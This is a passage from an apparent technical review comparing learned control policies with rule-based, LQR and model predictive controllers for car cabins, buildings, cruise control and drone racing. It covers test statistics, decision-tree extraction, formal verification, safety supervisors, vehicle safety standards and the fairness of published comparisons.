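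Ishihara and Igarashi tried six versions of a learning method, and each produced 10,000 sets of weights. Over 98% of the sets handled all 16 practice drives. They then took the sets that also kept the speed smooth and tested them on 697 new drives. Only 6 to 8% of these sets handled every drive. All the controllers contain the same 20 rules, so nobody could pick out the reliable ones by reading the rules. An engineer who tuned the weights by hand would have the same difficulty predicting their combined effect.

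### Testing in simulated drives

In scenario testing, an engineer runs the controller through many situations and counts the failures. This works equally well for rules and networks because the engineer doesn't need to understand either.

If a controller fails in a fraction $p$ of situations, it gets through $n$ independent runs without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean test still allows at 95% confidence:

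$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The cabin study's test set had 200 runs, which gives a result of about 1.5%. A controller that fogs the windscreen on one trip in 67 would still have a 5% chance of completing all 200 runs without fogging it. Someone who drives twice a day would see the windscreen fog about once a month.

Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. The simulator could complete them in about 13 minutes at the speed of the cabin study's training. They would take almost a year of non-stop driving in a real car, at nearly 17 minutes each.

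These figures hold only if the test situations resemble the ones the car will encounter. The cabin study sampled outside temperatures from 0 to 40 °C, so 30,000 runs without a failure in that range would provide no evidence of how the controller performs at −10 °C. A random test can also miss rare conditions within its range. A condition that occurs on one trip in 200 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 200 random trips.

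A test also loses its value once the designer uses it to improve the controller. Ishihara and Igarashi stopped each learning run as soon as the weights handled all 16 practice drives, so the 98% pass rate is weak evidence of how the controllers would do elsewhere. Most of the 697 new drives formed a grid, with five values each for the two cars' speeds, the initial gap and the target distance. A grid makes it harder to overlook a combination, but it isn't a random sample of traffic, so applying the formula above to its results wouldn't give a failure rate on the road. A designer who retrains after a failed test needs new random runs for the final count.

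### Turning a policy into a tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the room below 21 °C?", that ends in an action. Each possible ending is called a leaf. To extract a tree from a policy, an engineer records what the policy does in many situations and has a program fit a tree to the records.

An, Ding and Du (2024), in *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, extracted trees for heating and cooling a simulated five-zone building. They started with a learned model of the building and a planner that tries random sequences of set-points on it. An existing planner of this kind was so erratic that it could choose either 15 °C or 22 °C in the same situation, each with a probability above 10%. They therefore recorded the most frequent choice in each situation. They took the situations from historical data and added a little random variation.

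The questions on the way to a leaf define exactly which situations it handles, so a program can check every leaf. An and colleagues required the set-point to be above the room temperature whenever the room was too cold, and below it whenever the room was too warm. In the tree for Tucson, 88 of the 1,646 leaves failed the requirement for cold rooms, and the program changed their set-points to the middle of the comfort range. None of the 599 leaves in the tree for Pittsburgh failed. This restores much of what the rule table offered, because a faulty entry can be found and corrected on its own. However, a program does the checking, since few people would work through 1,646 leaves.

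The requirement covers only the direction of the correction. For rooms that are already comfortable, An and colleagues estimated the chance of staying comfortable at 94.6% in Pittsburgh and 95.1% in Tucson. The estimate covers a single 15-minute step, which they argue is equivalent to checking a longer run. But if the steps were independent, a 94.6% chance per step would leave only a 33% chance of staying comfortable for five hours. Failures probably cluster in certain weather, which would make the true figure higher, but the one-step estimate isn't enough to determine by how much.

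Trees this large may not be necessary. In the same study, control stopped improving after about 100 recorded decisions, but the trees kept growing as the program added more. Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025) limited the size from the start in *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees*. Their policy chooses one of five power levels for a heat pump from the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures and the lower comfort limit. They extracted trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 questions, adding each new question at the leaf where the tree differed most from the policy. These trees came closer to the policy's reward than evenly grown trees of the same size, provided they had enough questions. A tree with seven questions has eight leaves, which is about as much to read as the nine-entry table. But the test lasted only 14 days. Even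 if those days were independent and none were bad, the formula for clean tests would allow a bad-day rate of up to 19%.

How much performance a small tree loses depends on the task. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, shrank trees by removing the branches the controller used least, and kept each cut only if the reward stayed above a limit. In a simulated spacecraft landing task, a tree with 1,024 leaves earned 90% of the original policy's reward and one with 32 leaves earned 78%. A tree with 116 leaves earned only 52%, but results varied so much between landings that the trees' ranking is unreliable. For a simulated walking robot, even the unpruned tree earned less than half of the original reward. Ringer and Tokic also acknowledge that the number of leaves is a rough measure of readability, since people may find a larger tree easier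 to follow if it uses familiar quantities.

An extracted tree only approximates the policy it came from, so a check on the tree applies to the car only if the tree runs in the car. If the network runs instead, the tree only explains the network and is most likely to be wrong in rare situations, where the program that extracted it had few records to learn from.

### Proving limits for a small network

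Formal verification calculates what a controller can do over a whole range of inputs at once. Suppose a tiny network sets the fan speed, in litres per second, from the temperature $T$:

$$10\max(0,\,T-24) - 10\max(0,\,T-30)$$

The engineer wants proof that the fan stays below 90 whenever $T$ is between 26 and 34 °C. Over that range, the part before the minus sign lies between 20 and 100 and the part after it between 0 and 40. A verifier that bounds the two parts separately can conclude only that the fan speed is between −20 and 100, which is not enough. It then splits the range and tries again:

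| Temperature | Before the minus sign | After the minus sign | Bounds on fan speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26–30 °C | 20–60 | 0 | 20–60 |
| 30–32 °C | 60–80 | 0–20 | 40–80 |
| 32–34 °C | 80–100 | 20–40 | 40–80 |

All three upper bounds are below 90, so the limit holds for every temperature in the range, including those that testing might miss. The bounds are loose, because the fan speed never exceeds 60.

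*Extending Neural Network Verification* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) applies a related method to a neural thermostat with two hidden layers of ten neurons. It proves that the thermostat breaks its rule for switching off the heater at some temperatures between 22 and 23 °C. Exact analysis of this kind may have to split the inputs at every neuron. With 20 neurons, this could produce about a million pieces, and each additional neuron can double the number.

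A controller's actions also affect its later inputs, so a verifier has to follow the machine over time. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, did this for a cruise-control network with five layers of 20 neurons, which drives a car behind one that brakes. Their program takes a set of starting positions and speeds and calculates bounds on where both cars could be after each tenth of a second. The gap must never fall below 10 metres plus the distance travelled in 1.4 seconds, which is 52 metres at 30 metres a second. The proof covers five seconds of driving and took half a second to compute, compared with ten seconds for the next fastest program.

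Eight of the benchmark's twelve requirements hold, and Akinwande and colleagues proved six of those eight. No program in their comparison could prove the other two, which concerned a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft. Those results were "inconclusive", meaning that the bounds were too loose, not that the controller is unsafe. Ordinary simulated runs found violations of the four requirements that don't hold, so it makes sense to test first and save the proofs for controllers that pass.

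The cruise-control proof is also narrow. Each car's starting speed varies by only 0.2 metres a second, and the result depends on the equations of motion being right. A similar proof for the cabin would use three fairly simple heat-balance equations, but it would have to cover 500 steps for a 17-minute trip, ten times as many as the cruise-control proof covers. It couldn't cover fogged glass, because the equations leave out humidity.

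Ziadi and colleagues had no simple equations to work with, because a large simulation program calculated their building's temperatures. Instead, they tried to bound how far the temperatures could differ from recorded ones. Their bound on how sharply the network reacts is proven. For the building, they used the largest reactions in the recorded data, but the true maximum may be larger. They concluded that every recorded temperature had to stay about 1 °C inside the limits of 20 and 26 °C. All the recorded temperatures met this requirement after the retraining with almost all the weight on comfort.

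The argument also assumes that every possible state is close to a recorded one. Ziadi and colleagues checked this by measuring the distance from each recorded state to its nearest recorded neighbour, but this check can miss gaps in the data. If all the records were clustered around 21 °C and 25 °C, for example, each would have a near neighbour even though none was close to 23 °C. A simulated year has 52,560 steps, far too few to closely cover every combination of eight room temperatures. The certificate is reasonable evidence for conditions like those in the data, and Ziadi and colleagues say its validity depends on the conditions the data cover.

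### A supervisor with its own rules

A supervisor is a small program between the policy and the machine. It passes on each of the policy's actions unless the action would break a limit, in which case it substitutes a safer one. An engineer can read the whole supervisor, however large the policy is.

Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility*, tested a supervisor for a learned heating policy in a simulated Swiss bedroom. The grid operator sometimes requests that the building use less energy than usual over a period of up to ten hours. The supervisor divides the remaining energy allowance by the remaining time, adds a tolerance and caps the heating power at the result. For example, with 2 kWh left for four hours and a tolerance of 20%, the cap is 0.6 kW, whatever power the policy selects. The tolerance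 is larger when the room is cold or electricity is cheap, and it shrinks towards the end of the period.

| Controller, over one month | Discomfort (kelvin-hours) | Energy (kWh) | Grid requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written on-off rules | 97.12 | 134.62 | Ignored |
| Learned policy | 100.56 | 63.68 | Not always met |
| Learned policy with supervisor | 103.56 | 69.02 | Always met |

The supervisor guaranteed behavior that the policy had usually shown without it, and added only 3% to the discomfort. The requests had a much larger effect, since a policy trained without them had 75.62 kelvin-hours of discomfort. Jüni and colleagues also report that the supervised policy was 45.5% more comfortable than the hand-written rules in a three-day test, but over the month it was slightly less comfortable.

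As with a minimum flow of fresh air, the guarantee was possible because the supervisor controls the heating directly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same distinction between limits on actions and limits on future sensor readings when it describes live experiments on the cooling systems of two commercial buildings.

Designers can easily put a firm limit on the wrong quantity. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, ran a learned policy for a month in an occupied house in Indiana, with a floor of 17 °C on the thermostat setting. The policy used 20.9% less energy than a constant setting would have (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 38.3%), but the occupants reported discomfort three times. The floor limited only the setting, and a setting well above 17 °C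 can still be too cold for the occupants.

A supervisor also needs a safe action to take when it steps in. *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control* (2024) describes a home energy system with a safety layer that can fall back on a policy chosen in advance. In a car, the fallback could be the ordinary demist setting when the windscreen is about to fog. The engineer should record how often the supervisor steps in, because if it does so on most winter trips, the fallback is keeping the windscreen clear rather than the trained policy.

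### Written rules with learned weights

Ishihara and Igarashi's method falls between a rule table and a free policy. People write the rules, and the learner sets only their weights. The 20 rules cover every combination of a long or short gap, a fast or slow car, and five pedal actions, so they include some terrible ones, such as accelerating strongly when the car is already fast and close to the one in front. Every rule starts with a weight of 0.05. After each drive, the learner adjusts the weights based on the reward and how much each rule supported the actions taken.

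In the examples shown, the weights of two rules rose well above the rest: strong acceleration when the car is slow and far behind, and strong braking when it is fast and close. The weights of the two opposite rules fell. An engineer can quickly see that this makes sense, and could delete the dangerous rules.

The other weights are harder to interpret. Ten of the rules cover mixed cases, such as a long gap and a fast car, and seem to matter little for this task. The original learning method changed their weights a lot anyway, which could lead a reader to see meaning that isn't there. A revised method, which penalises sudden changes in the pedals, left them close to 0.05. Fewer sets of weights passed all 697 test drives when the reward favoured reaching the target distance quickly than when it only penalised failure. With the most successful method, the number fell from 761 to 649.

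The same idea would suit the cabin. A learner could keep the nine entries and choose the vent temperature and fan speed for each, giving 18 numbers that an engineer could read and correct afterwards. This controller might well score lower than the free policy, which also responds to the outside temperature and operates the recirculation flap. If the nine entries don't include humidity, no choice of the 18 numbers will make the controller respond to it.

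### What vehicle safety standards ask

ISO 26262, the main international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The manufacturer rates each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. It then writes safety requirements, which have to be unambiguous and verifiable. An assessor must be able to trace each requirement from the hazard, through the design, to the test that confirms it.

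ISO 21448 covers systems, mainly for driver assistance and automated driving, that can't cope safely with some situations even when they have no fault. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, builds on ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 to cover artificial intelligence. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for the learned part of a system, manage the quality of its data and argue from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

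If a windscreen fogs because a humidity sensor breaks, the cause is a malfunction, as in ISO 26262. If every part works but the policy recirculates damp air because its objective did not account for fog, the cause is a shortcoming of the kind ISO 21448 describes.

An objective alone makes a poor safety requirement. A car can pass or fail a requirement such as "Clear 90% of the driver's main view within 10 minutes at −3 °C", but a score of −0.36 per step has no pass mark, and a comfortable cabin can offset fogged glass in the total. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues note that a controller can be certified only if its designers declare the conditions it must stay within and measure violations in the same terms. This calls for an explicit limit on fogging rather than a weighted sum that includes it.

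An assessor can still use the objective as part of the audit trail if the designer records which aim each term serves and where each weight comes from. In the cabin study, an assessor could have found the tenfold mismatch by comparing the stated 300 W per point of comfort with the published results.

For the windscreen, a manufacturer could assign the safety requirement to a supervisor and leave the learned policy to handle comfort and energy. ISO 26262 allows this kind of division if the manufacturer can show that the policy cannot interfere with the supervisor. The assessor would then trace the requirement to a short program that people can read, and to a demisting test done with the policy running.

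## Whether the gain comes from learning or from stating the objective

The argument's last premise is that a learned policy outperforms the rules an engineer would otherwise have written. Even if it does, learning may not be the reason, because engineers have derived controllers from weighted objectives without learning since about 1960. A learned policy can do better because someone stated the objective, because the learner searched well, or because nobody had properly tuned the rules it was compared with.

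### Choosing weights since 1960

The engineer Rudolf Kalman published the theory of the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) in 1960. The designer supplies a linear model of the machine and an objective, which is a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort. A formula then gives the feedback controller that minimizes this sum.

A cabin with a single temperature is enough to show how this works. Let $x$ be the number of degrees above the target, $G$ the heat the cabin loses per degree, $C$ its heat capacity, and $u$ any heating power beyond what holds the target:

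$$C\frac{dx}{dt} = -Gx + u$$

The designer wants to minimise

$$\int_0^\infty \left(q\,x^2 + r\,u^2\right)dt$$

where $q$ is the weight on temperature errors and $r$ the weight on effort. The best controller is proportional, $u = -kx$, so only the gain $k$ is unknown. Under this controller the error shrinks exponentially from its starting value $x_0$, and the total cost comes to

$$\frac{C x_0^2}{2}\cdot\frac{q + r k^2}{G + k}$$

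The gain that minimises this is

$$k = \sqrt{G^2 + \frac{q}{r}} - G$$

Only the ratio of the two weights matters. The square root of $q/r$ is the heating power, in watts, that the objective penalizes as much as an error of one degree. The table uses a heat loss of 43 W per degree, as in the earlier example of the 2017 cabin with some outside air coming in.

| Power as costly as one degree | Best gain | Lasting error from 100 W of unexpected sun |
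|---|---|---|
| 30 W | 9 W per degree | 1.9 °C |
| 100 W | 66 W per degree | 0.9 °C |
| 300 W | 260 W per degree | 0.3 °C |
| 1,000 W | 958 W per degree | 0.1 °C |

### Every gain implies a weight

The formula also works backwards:

$$\frac{q}{r} = k^2 + 2Gk$$

Any positive gain gives a positive ratio. Suppose an engineer tries out gains in this cabin and settles on 200 W per degree. That controller is optimal for a designer who thinks one degree is as bad as 239 W, whether or not the engineer thought about that comparison.

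In 1964 Kalman asked when this holds for machines with several states and one input. A stable feedback rule is optimal for some quadratic cost exactly when

$$|1 + L(i\omega)| \ge 1 \quad \text{at every frequency } \omega$$

Here $L$ is the loop gain, the factor by which the machine and controller together change a signal on one trip around the loop. The condition means that, at every frequency, the feedback does not amplify a disturbance that enters alongside the control action.

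Many hand-tuned controllers pass this test, but some common ones fail. If the heater takes time to warm up and the controller responds only to the cabin temperature, $L$ becomes a small negative number at high frequencies, and $|1 + L|$ drops below 1. No choice of weights makes that controller optimal, whatever its gain. To be optimal, it would also have to respond to the heater's state.

In the cabin with one temperature, choosing a weight is another way of tuning the gain. If the cabin recovers too slowly, a designer can either raise $q$ and recalculate the gain or raise $k$ directly.

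Weights save more work on larger machines. A cabin with three temperatures and two actuators needs six gains, and changing one weight adjusts all six. If the car gets better insulation, the formula recalculates the gains from the same weights. As a rule of thumb, engineers first set each weight to one divided by the square of the largest acceptable value. With limits of 2 °C and 1,000 W, one degree counts as much as 500 W, and the gain is 459 W per degree. The designer then usually adjusts the weights by trial.

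Brusey and colleagues describe learning as a way for designers to set priorities instead of writing rules. The LQR already lets designers do this for machines that a linear model describes well.

### Model predictive control

The LQR formula doesn't account for the heater's power limit, so it can set a 2 kW heater to 5 kW. Model predictive control (MPC), which Shi and Jones used for their comfort budgets, optimises a new plan at every step, so it can rule out any plan that needs more power than the heater can supply.

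The MPC controller that Mulayim and colleagues tested in an Indiana house planned 24 hours ahead in one-hour steps. Its cost was in dollars:

$$w_d \max_t u_t + \sum_t \left(w_e\,u_t + w_c\,|T_t - T_t^{\text{target}}|\right)$$

where $u_t$ is the electric power in hour $t$. Electricity cost \$0.15 per kilowatt-hour, and each kilowatt of the day's peak cost \$0.80. Every 12 hours, a program set the price of a degree-hour, $w_c$, to the lowest value at which it predicted that fewer than 10% of people would be dissatisfied. It then multiplied this price by 1.1 for the day and 0.2 for the night, factors that engineers had tuned by hand.

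Learning does add some benefits beyond those of stating the objective. MPC solvers usually need a cost that changes smoothly, whereas a learner needs only a score that a program can calculate, such as the 2017 reward with its jump at the edge of the comfort range. A learner also does most of its computing in advance, so a small processor in the car only has to evaluate the finished policy, which need not contain a model of the machine.

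Training usually does need a model, though. Mulayim and colleagues point out that building a detailed simulator for each house brings back the engineering work that learning was meant to avoid.

### A drone race between two objectives

Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, tried to separate the effect of learning from the effect of the objective. They raced a small drone through seven gates under three controllers. One used MPC to follow a precomputed trajectory that specified where the drone should be at every moment. Another, called contouring control, used MPC to move as fast as possible along a path while staying close to it. The third was a learned policy with no path at all. Its reward at each step was

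$$\|g - p_{k-1}\| - \|g - p_k\| - 0.01\,\|\omega_k\|$$

where $g$ is the centre of the next gate, $p_k$ the drone's position and $\omega_k$ its rate of rotation. A crash lost 10 points.

The table gives the average lap time and the share of successful runs. All three controllers were designed with the simple simulator.

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
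| Simple simulator | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

In earlier work, engineers made the two MPC controllers reliable on a real drone by slowing them down to 6.12 seconds with trajectory tracking and 5.8 seconds with contouring control.

Song and colleagues then gave the learner the same trajectory-tracking objective as MPC, and the learned policy followed the trajectory less closely than MPC did. Both flew a 4.9-second lap in the simple simulator and failed in the realistic one. Next they trained the same learner on each objective and tested the policies in the realistic simulator. The policy rewarded for progress towards the gates passed all of them, while the policy rewarded for tracking failed. They concluded that learning had the advantage because "it optimizes a better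 objective", not because it optimises better.

The better objective still does not reward short lap times directly. If the drone passes through the centre of each gate, the progress terms over a lap add up to the total distance between the gates, however long the lap takes. The incentive to hurry comes from two technical settings, which are in effect part of the objective, as in the cabin. They are the discount factor and the fixed length of a training run, in which a faster drone passes more gates.

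The experiment also omitted MPC with the gate-progress objective, because the solver couldn't handle it. The results therefore show that the objective mattered a great deal, but not that using it required learning.

### Replies from model predictive control

*Rethinking Reference Trajectories in Agile Drone Racing* (Zhao, Guan and Li, 2025) tests the missing combination. Its controller makes thousands of random changes to the current plan, simulates each result, and averages the plans, giving more weight to those that score better on the objective. The method works with almost any objective and involves no training. Zhao, Guan and Li did have to add rules for when to switch to the next gate and a penalty to keep each new plan close to the current one.

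In simulation, three laps of the track with seven gates took 17.16 seconds with gate progress and 17.10 seconds with ordinary contouring control. On a small real circuit, gate progress took 6.56 seconds and ordinary contouring control took 5.84 seconds. Gate progress was not the fastest objective on any track. Zhao and colleagues' experiments show that MPC can use an objective taken from learning, but not that this objective shortens lap times.

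*MPCC++* (2024), which shares two authors with the original drone study, keeps the contouring objective and adds a limit, a tunnel through the gates that the drone should stay inside. A program tuned the controller's eight settings, most of them weights, to minimize lap times, using 600 simulated runs of three laps each.

| Real drone | Lap time | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Contouring control, tuned by program | 5.67 s | 59% |
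| The same with the tunnel | 5.41 s | 100% |
| The same with the tunnel and a model corrected with flight data | 5.38 s | 100% |
| Learned policy from the 2023 study | 5.35 s | 85% |

The tunnel made most of the difference, so a well-chosen limit could also provide the reliability that the 2023 study credited to a better objective. The weights in this controller are now settings that a program adjusts, much like gains, and no longer express anyone's priorities. The real objective is the lap time used to judge them.

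*Race to Recovery* (2026) calls learning the strongest demonstrated approach to racing and drifting, citing policies that beat human champions in a realistic car-racing game and in real drone races. It also notes that the policy in the racing game maximised progress along the centreline, much as contouring control does. MPC already used that objective, so a new objective can't explain all of the policy's success.

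### Trials on real heating and cooling

Most of the evidence on heating and cooling comes from simulations. A review by Kannari, Wessberg and colleagues (2025), *Reinforcement learning for control and optimization of real buildings*, found a lack of long-term studies. Before the Indiana trial, published tests of learned policies in homes totaled only 43 days.

Two other trials add evidence from larger cooling systems. Guo, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control*, ran a policy in a test office at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, with heated mannequins in place of workers. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier trial by DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane at a university and a mixed-use building. That trial's comfort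 result comes from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*.

| Trial | Baseline | Days compared | Energy saved | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, MPC | Constant thermostat setting | 23 against 65 | 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9%) | Acceptable |
| House, learning | Constant thermostat setting | 23 against 65 | 20.9% (2.6 to 38.4%) | Three complaints |
| Test office, learning | Fixed rules | 9 against 22 | 16.8% on mild days, almost none on hot days | Kept on mild days, lost on a hot day |
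| University, learning | Trane's rules | Alternating days | 9% | Limits met about as often as before |
| Mixed-use building, learning | Trane's rules | Alternating days | 13% | Limits met about as often as before |

In the house, the confidence intervals for MPC and learning overlap almost completely, and their difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.80). Both methods used objectives of nearly the same form. The trial therefore gives no reason to credit the savings to learning in particular.

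Much of the saving came from a colder house. The indoor temperature averaged 19.9 °C under the baseline, 19.1 °C under MPC and 18.3 °C under the learned policy. When Mulayim and colleagues corrected for this, the savings fell to 11.3% for MPC and 8.0% for learning. On a day averaging −5 °C outdoors, their fitted lines give about 77 kWh for the baseline and 63 kWh for the learned policy, if the indoor averages stay the same. Turning down the baseline's thermostat to average 18.3 °C indoors would cut its use to about 69 kWh, achieving more than half of the learned policy's saving without any engineering.

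Mulayim and colleagues attribute the learned policy's failure to keep the house warm to the weight its reward put on comfort, but the stated weight seems too high to explain it. The reward charged \$3 for each degree-hour, the price of 20 kWh of electricity. In both models fitted to the house, keeping it one degree warmer takes less than 2 kWh of heat an hour, and a heat pump uses less electricity than the heat it supplies. A policy that fully optimised this reward would therefore have kept the house warm.

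A more likely explanation is that the policy planned with a separate cost function, learned by imitating the old controller, and that the stated reward changed this function only gradually. Its weight on temperature began near zero and was still rising when the trial ended. The house was much colder than the stated objective alone would suggest.

Learning did appear to save labour. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that another house would need four days of instrument work with either method, then five days of control work for MPC or two for learning. The estimates are based on one house and two PhD students, each building their first real controller.

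The test office shows how much a result can depend on the baseline. During working hours, the baseline kept the outside-air damper 20% open in all weather. The learned policy could open it fully and use cool outside air in place of the chiller, and on mild days it did so for most of the day. Engineers have long written rules for this, and Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues include such a loop in their standard air-handling plant. The policy also chose between two chilled-water temperatures, while the baseline always used the colder one. The 16.8% gain was therefore measured against a controller that could not use free cooling, and a short rule might have captured most of it.

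On a hot afternoon, when free cooling was useless, the policy left the water at the warmer setting until a hand-written safety program intervened an hour later. Guo and colleagues suggest that the four days used in training included too little hot weather.

The 2022 trial had a stronger baseline, since Trane's rules were already running the buildings, and alternating days kept the weather similar. Of these results, it is the best evidence for learning. But its reward covered only energy. Luo and colleagues kept the comfort and equipment limits separate, rather than weighing comfort against energy, because they found it very hard to get people to name a penalty for breaking a limit.

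Their controller is also closer to MPC than the cabin policy is. At each step it considers up to 100,000 possible settings, using neural networks to predict each one's energy use and whether it is likely to break a limit. It discards those that are and usually picks the remaining setting with the lowest predicted energy use. Learning replaced the physical model, which would have taken a lot of work to build, but the controller still optimises while it runs.

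### Savings that move next door

A trial can also overstate savings by measuring too little of the building. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) describes a new controller that lets one room cool down. Heat then flows in from the neighbouring rooms, whose heating has to replace it.

In a simple case with two zones and slowly changing prices, the error as a share of the true saving is

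$$\frac{\alpha_{12}}{\alpha_{10}}$$

where $\alpha_{12}$ is the heat flow per degree between the controlled zone and the rest of the building, and $\alpha_{10}$ the flow per degree between the controlled zone and the outdoors. A room with no outside walls has an $\alpha_{10}$ of zero, so none of its apparent saving is real.

A simulated example covers five cold days in a building where the new controller runs a quarter of the floor area. The cost of heating that quarter fell from \$10.17 to \$8.34, an apparent saving of 18%. But the cost of heating the rest rose from \$30.49 to \$31.70, so the total for the building fell by 62 cents, or 1.5%.

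A 2025 review by Khabbazi and others covered 80 papers on field tests of advanced controllers in commercial buildings. Only 34 of the papers reported controlling a whole building. According to Khabbazi and Kircher, none of the other 46 explicitly accounted for heat from neighbouring zones when reporting savings. This omission affects MPC and learning equally, so it inflates the advantage of both over ordinary rules.

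### What a fair comparison takes

Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, examined how researchers compare learned drone controllers with a geometric controller, a hand-derived formula with eight adjustable gains. Four of the earlier papers on learning included such a controller, but nobody had tuned it for the objective used in the comparison or on the flight paths used in the test. The learned policies, by contrast, had always been trained on their objective.

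For their own simulated test, Kunapuli and colleagues had a program tune the geometric controller's eight gains, using the same reward and flight paths as the learned policy. Both controllers could see the next ten points of the path. The learned policy scored 14.2 out of 15 and the geometric controller 13.4. With an arm attached to the drone, the scores were 13.6 and 13.8, respectively. The learned policy recovered faster from a large error but had more lasting error.

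Learning kept a clear advantage when there was little time. With 0.79 seconds to catch a thrown ball, the learned policy succeeded 65% of the time and the geometric controller 30%. With 1.99 seconds, the figures were 99% and 97%. A cabin warms and cools over minutes, so controlling it is closer to the longer catch, although planning ahead is more useful in a cabin because its interior changes temperature slowly and it has many actuator settings.

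Comparisons between learning and MPC have similar problems. Liebeskind and colleagues list studies with conflicting results. In one, a learned policy saved 7.1% of a year's energy and several versions of MPC saved 7.2 to 8.4%. In another, learning achieved 62% of MPC's cost saving, and in a third it beat a simple MPC that had imperfect forecasts. Each study handled comfort in only one way per method, so the results don't separate the effect of the method from that of the formulation. In the Brussels house, the weight and formulation mattered more than the algorithm.

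The cabin study did not tune its hand-written controllers on the reward, and its commercial controller may have been designed for quietness instead. Changing only the sensor raised the time in comfort under bang-bang control from 13% to 55%, while the learned policy added a further 12 percentage points.

A fair test in the cabin would give both controllers the same three temperatures, any forecasts, the same 60 settings and the same reward. An automatic search could then tune the fuzzy table's 18 outputs and its definitions of "cold" and "hot" over the same 200,000 simulated runs the learner used. If the tuned table matched the learned policy, most of the published gain would come from stating an objective and searching for settings that score well on it. Engineers could then get that gain with a controller they can read.
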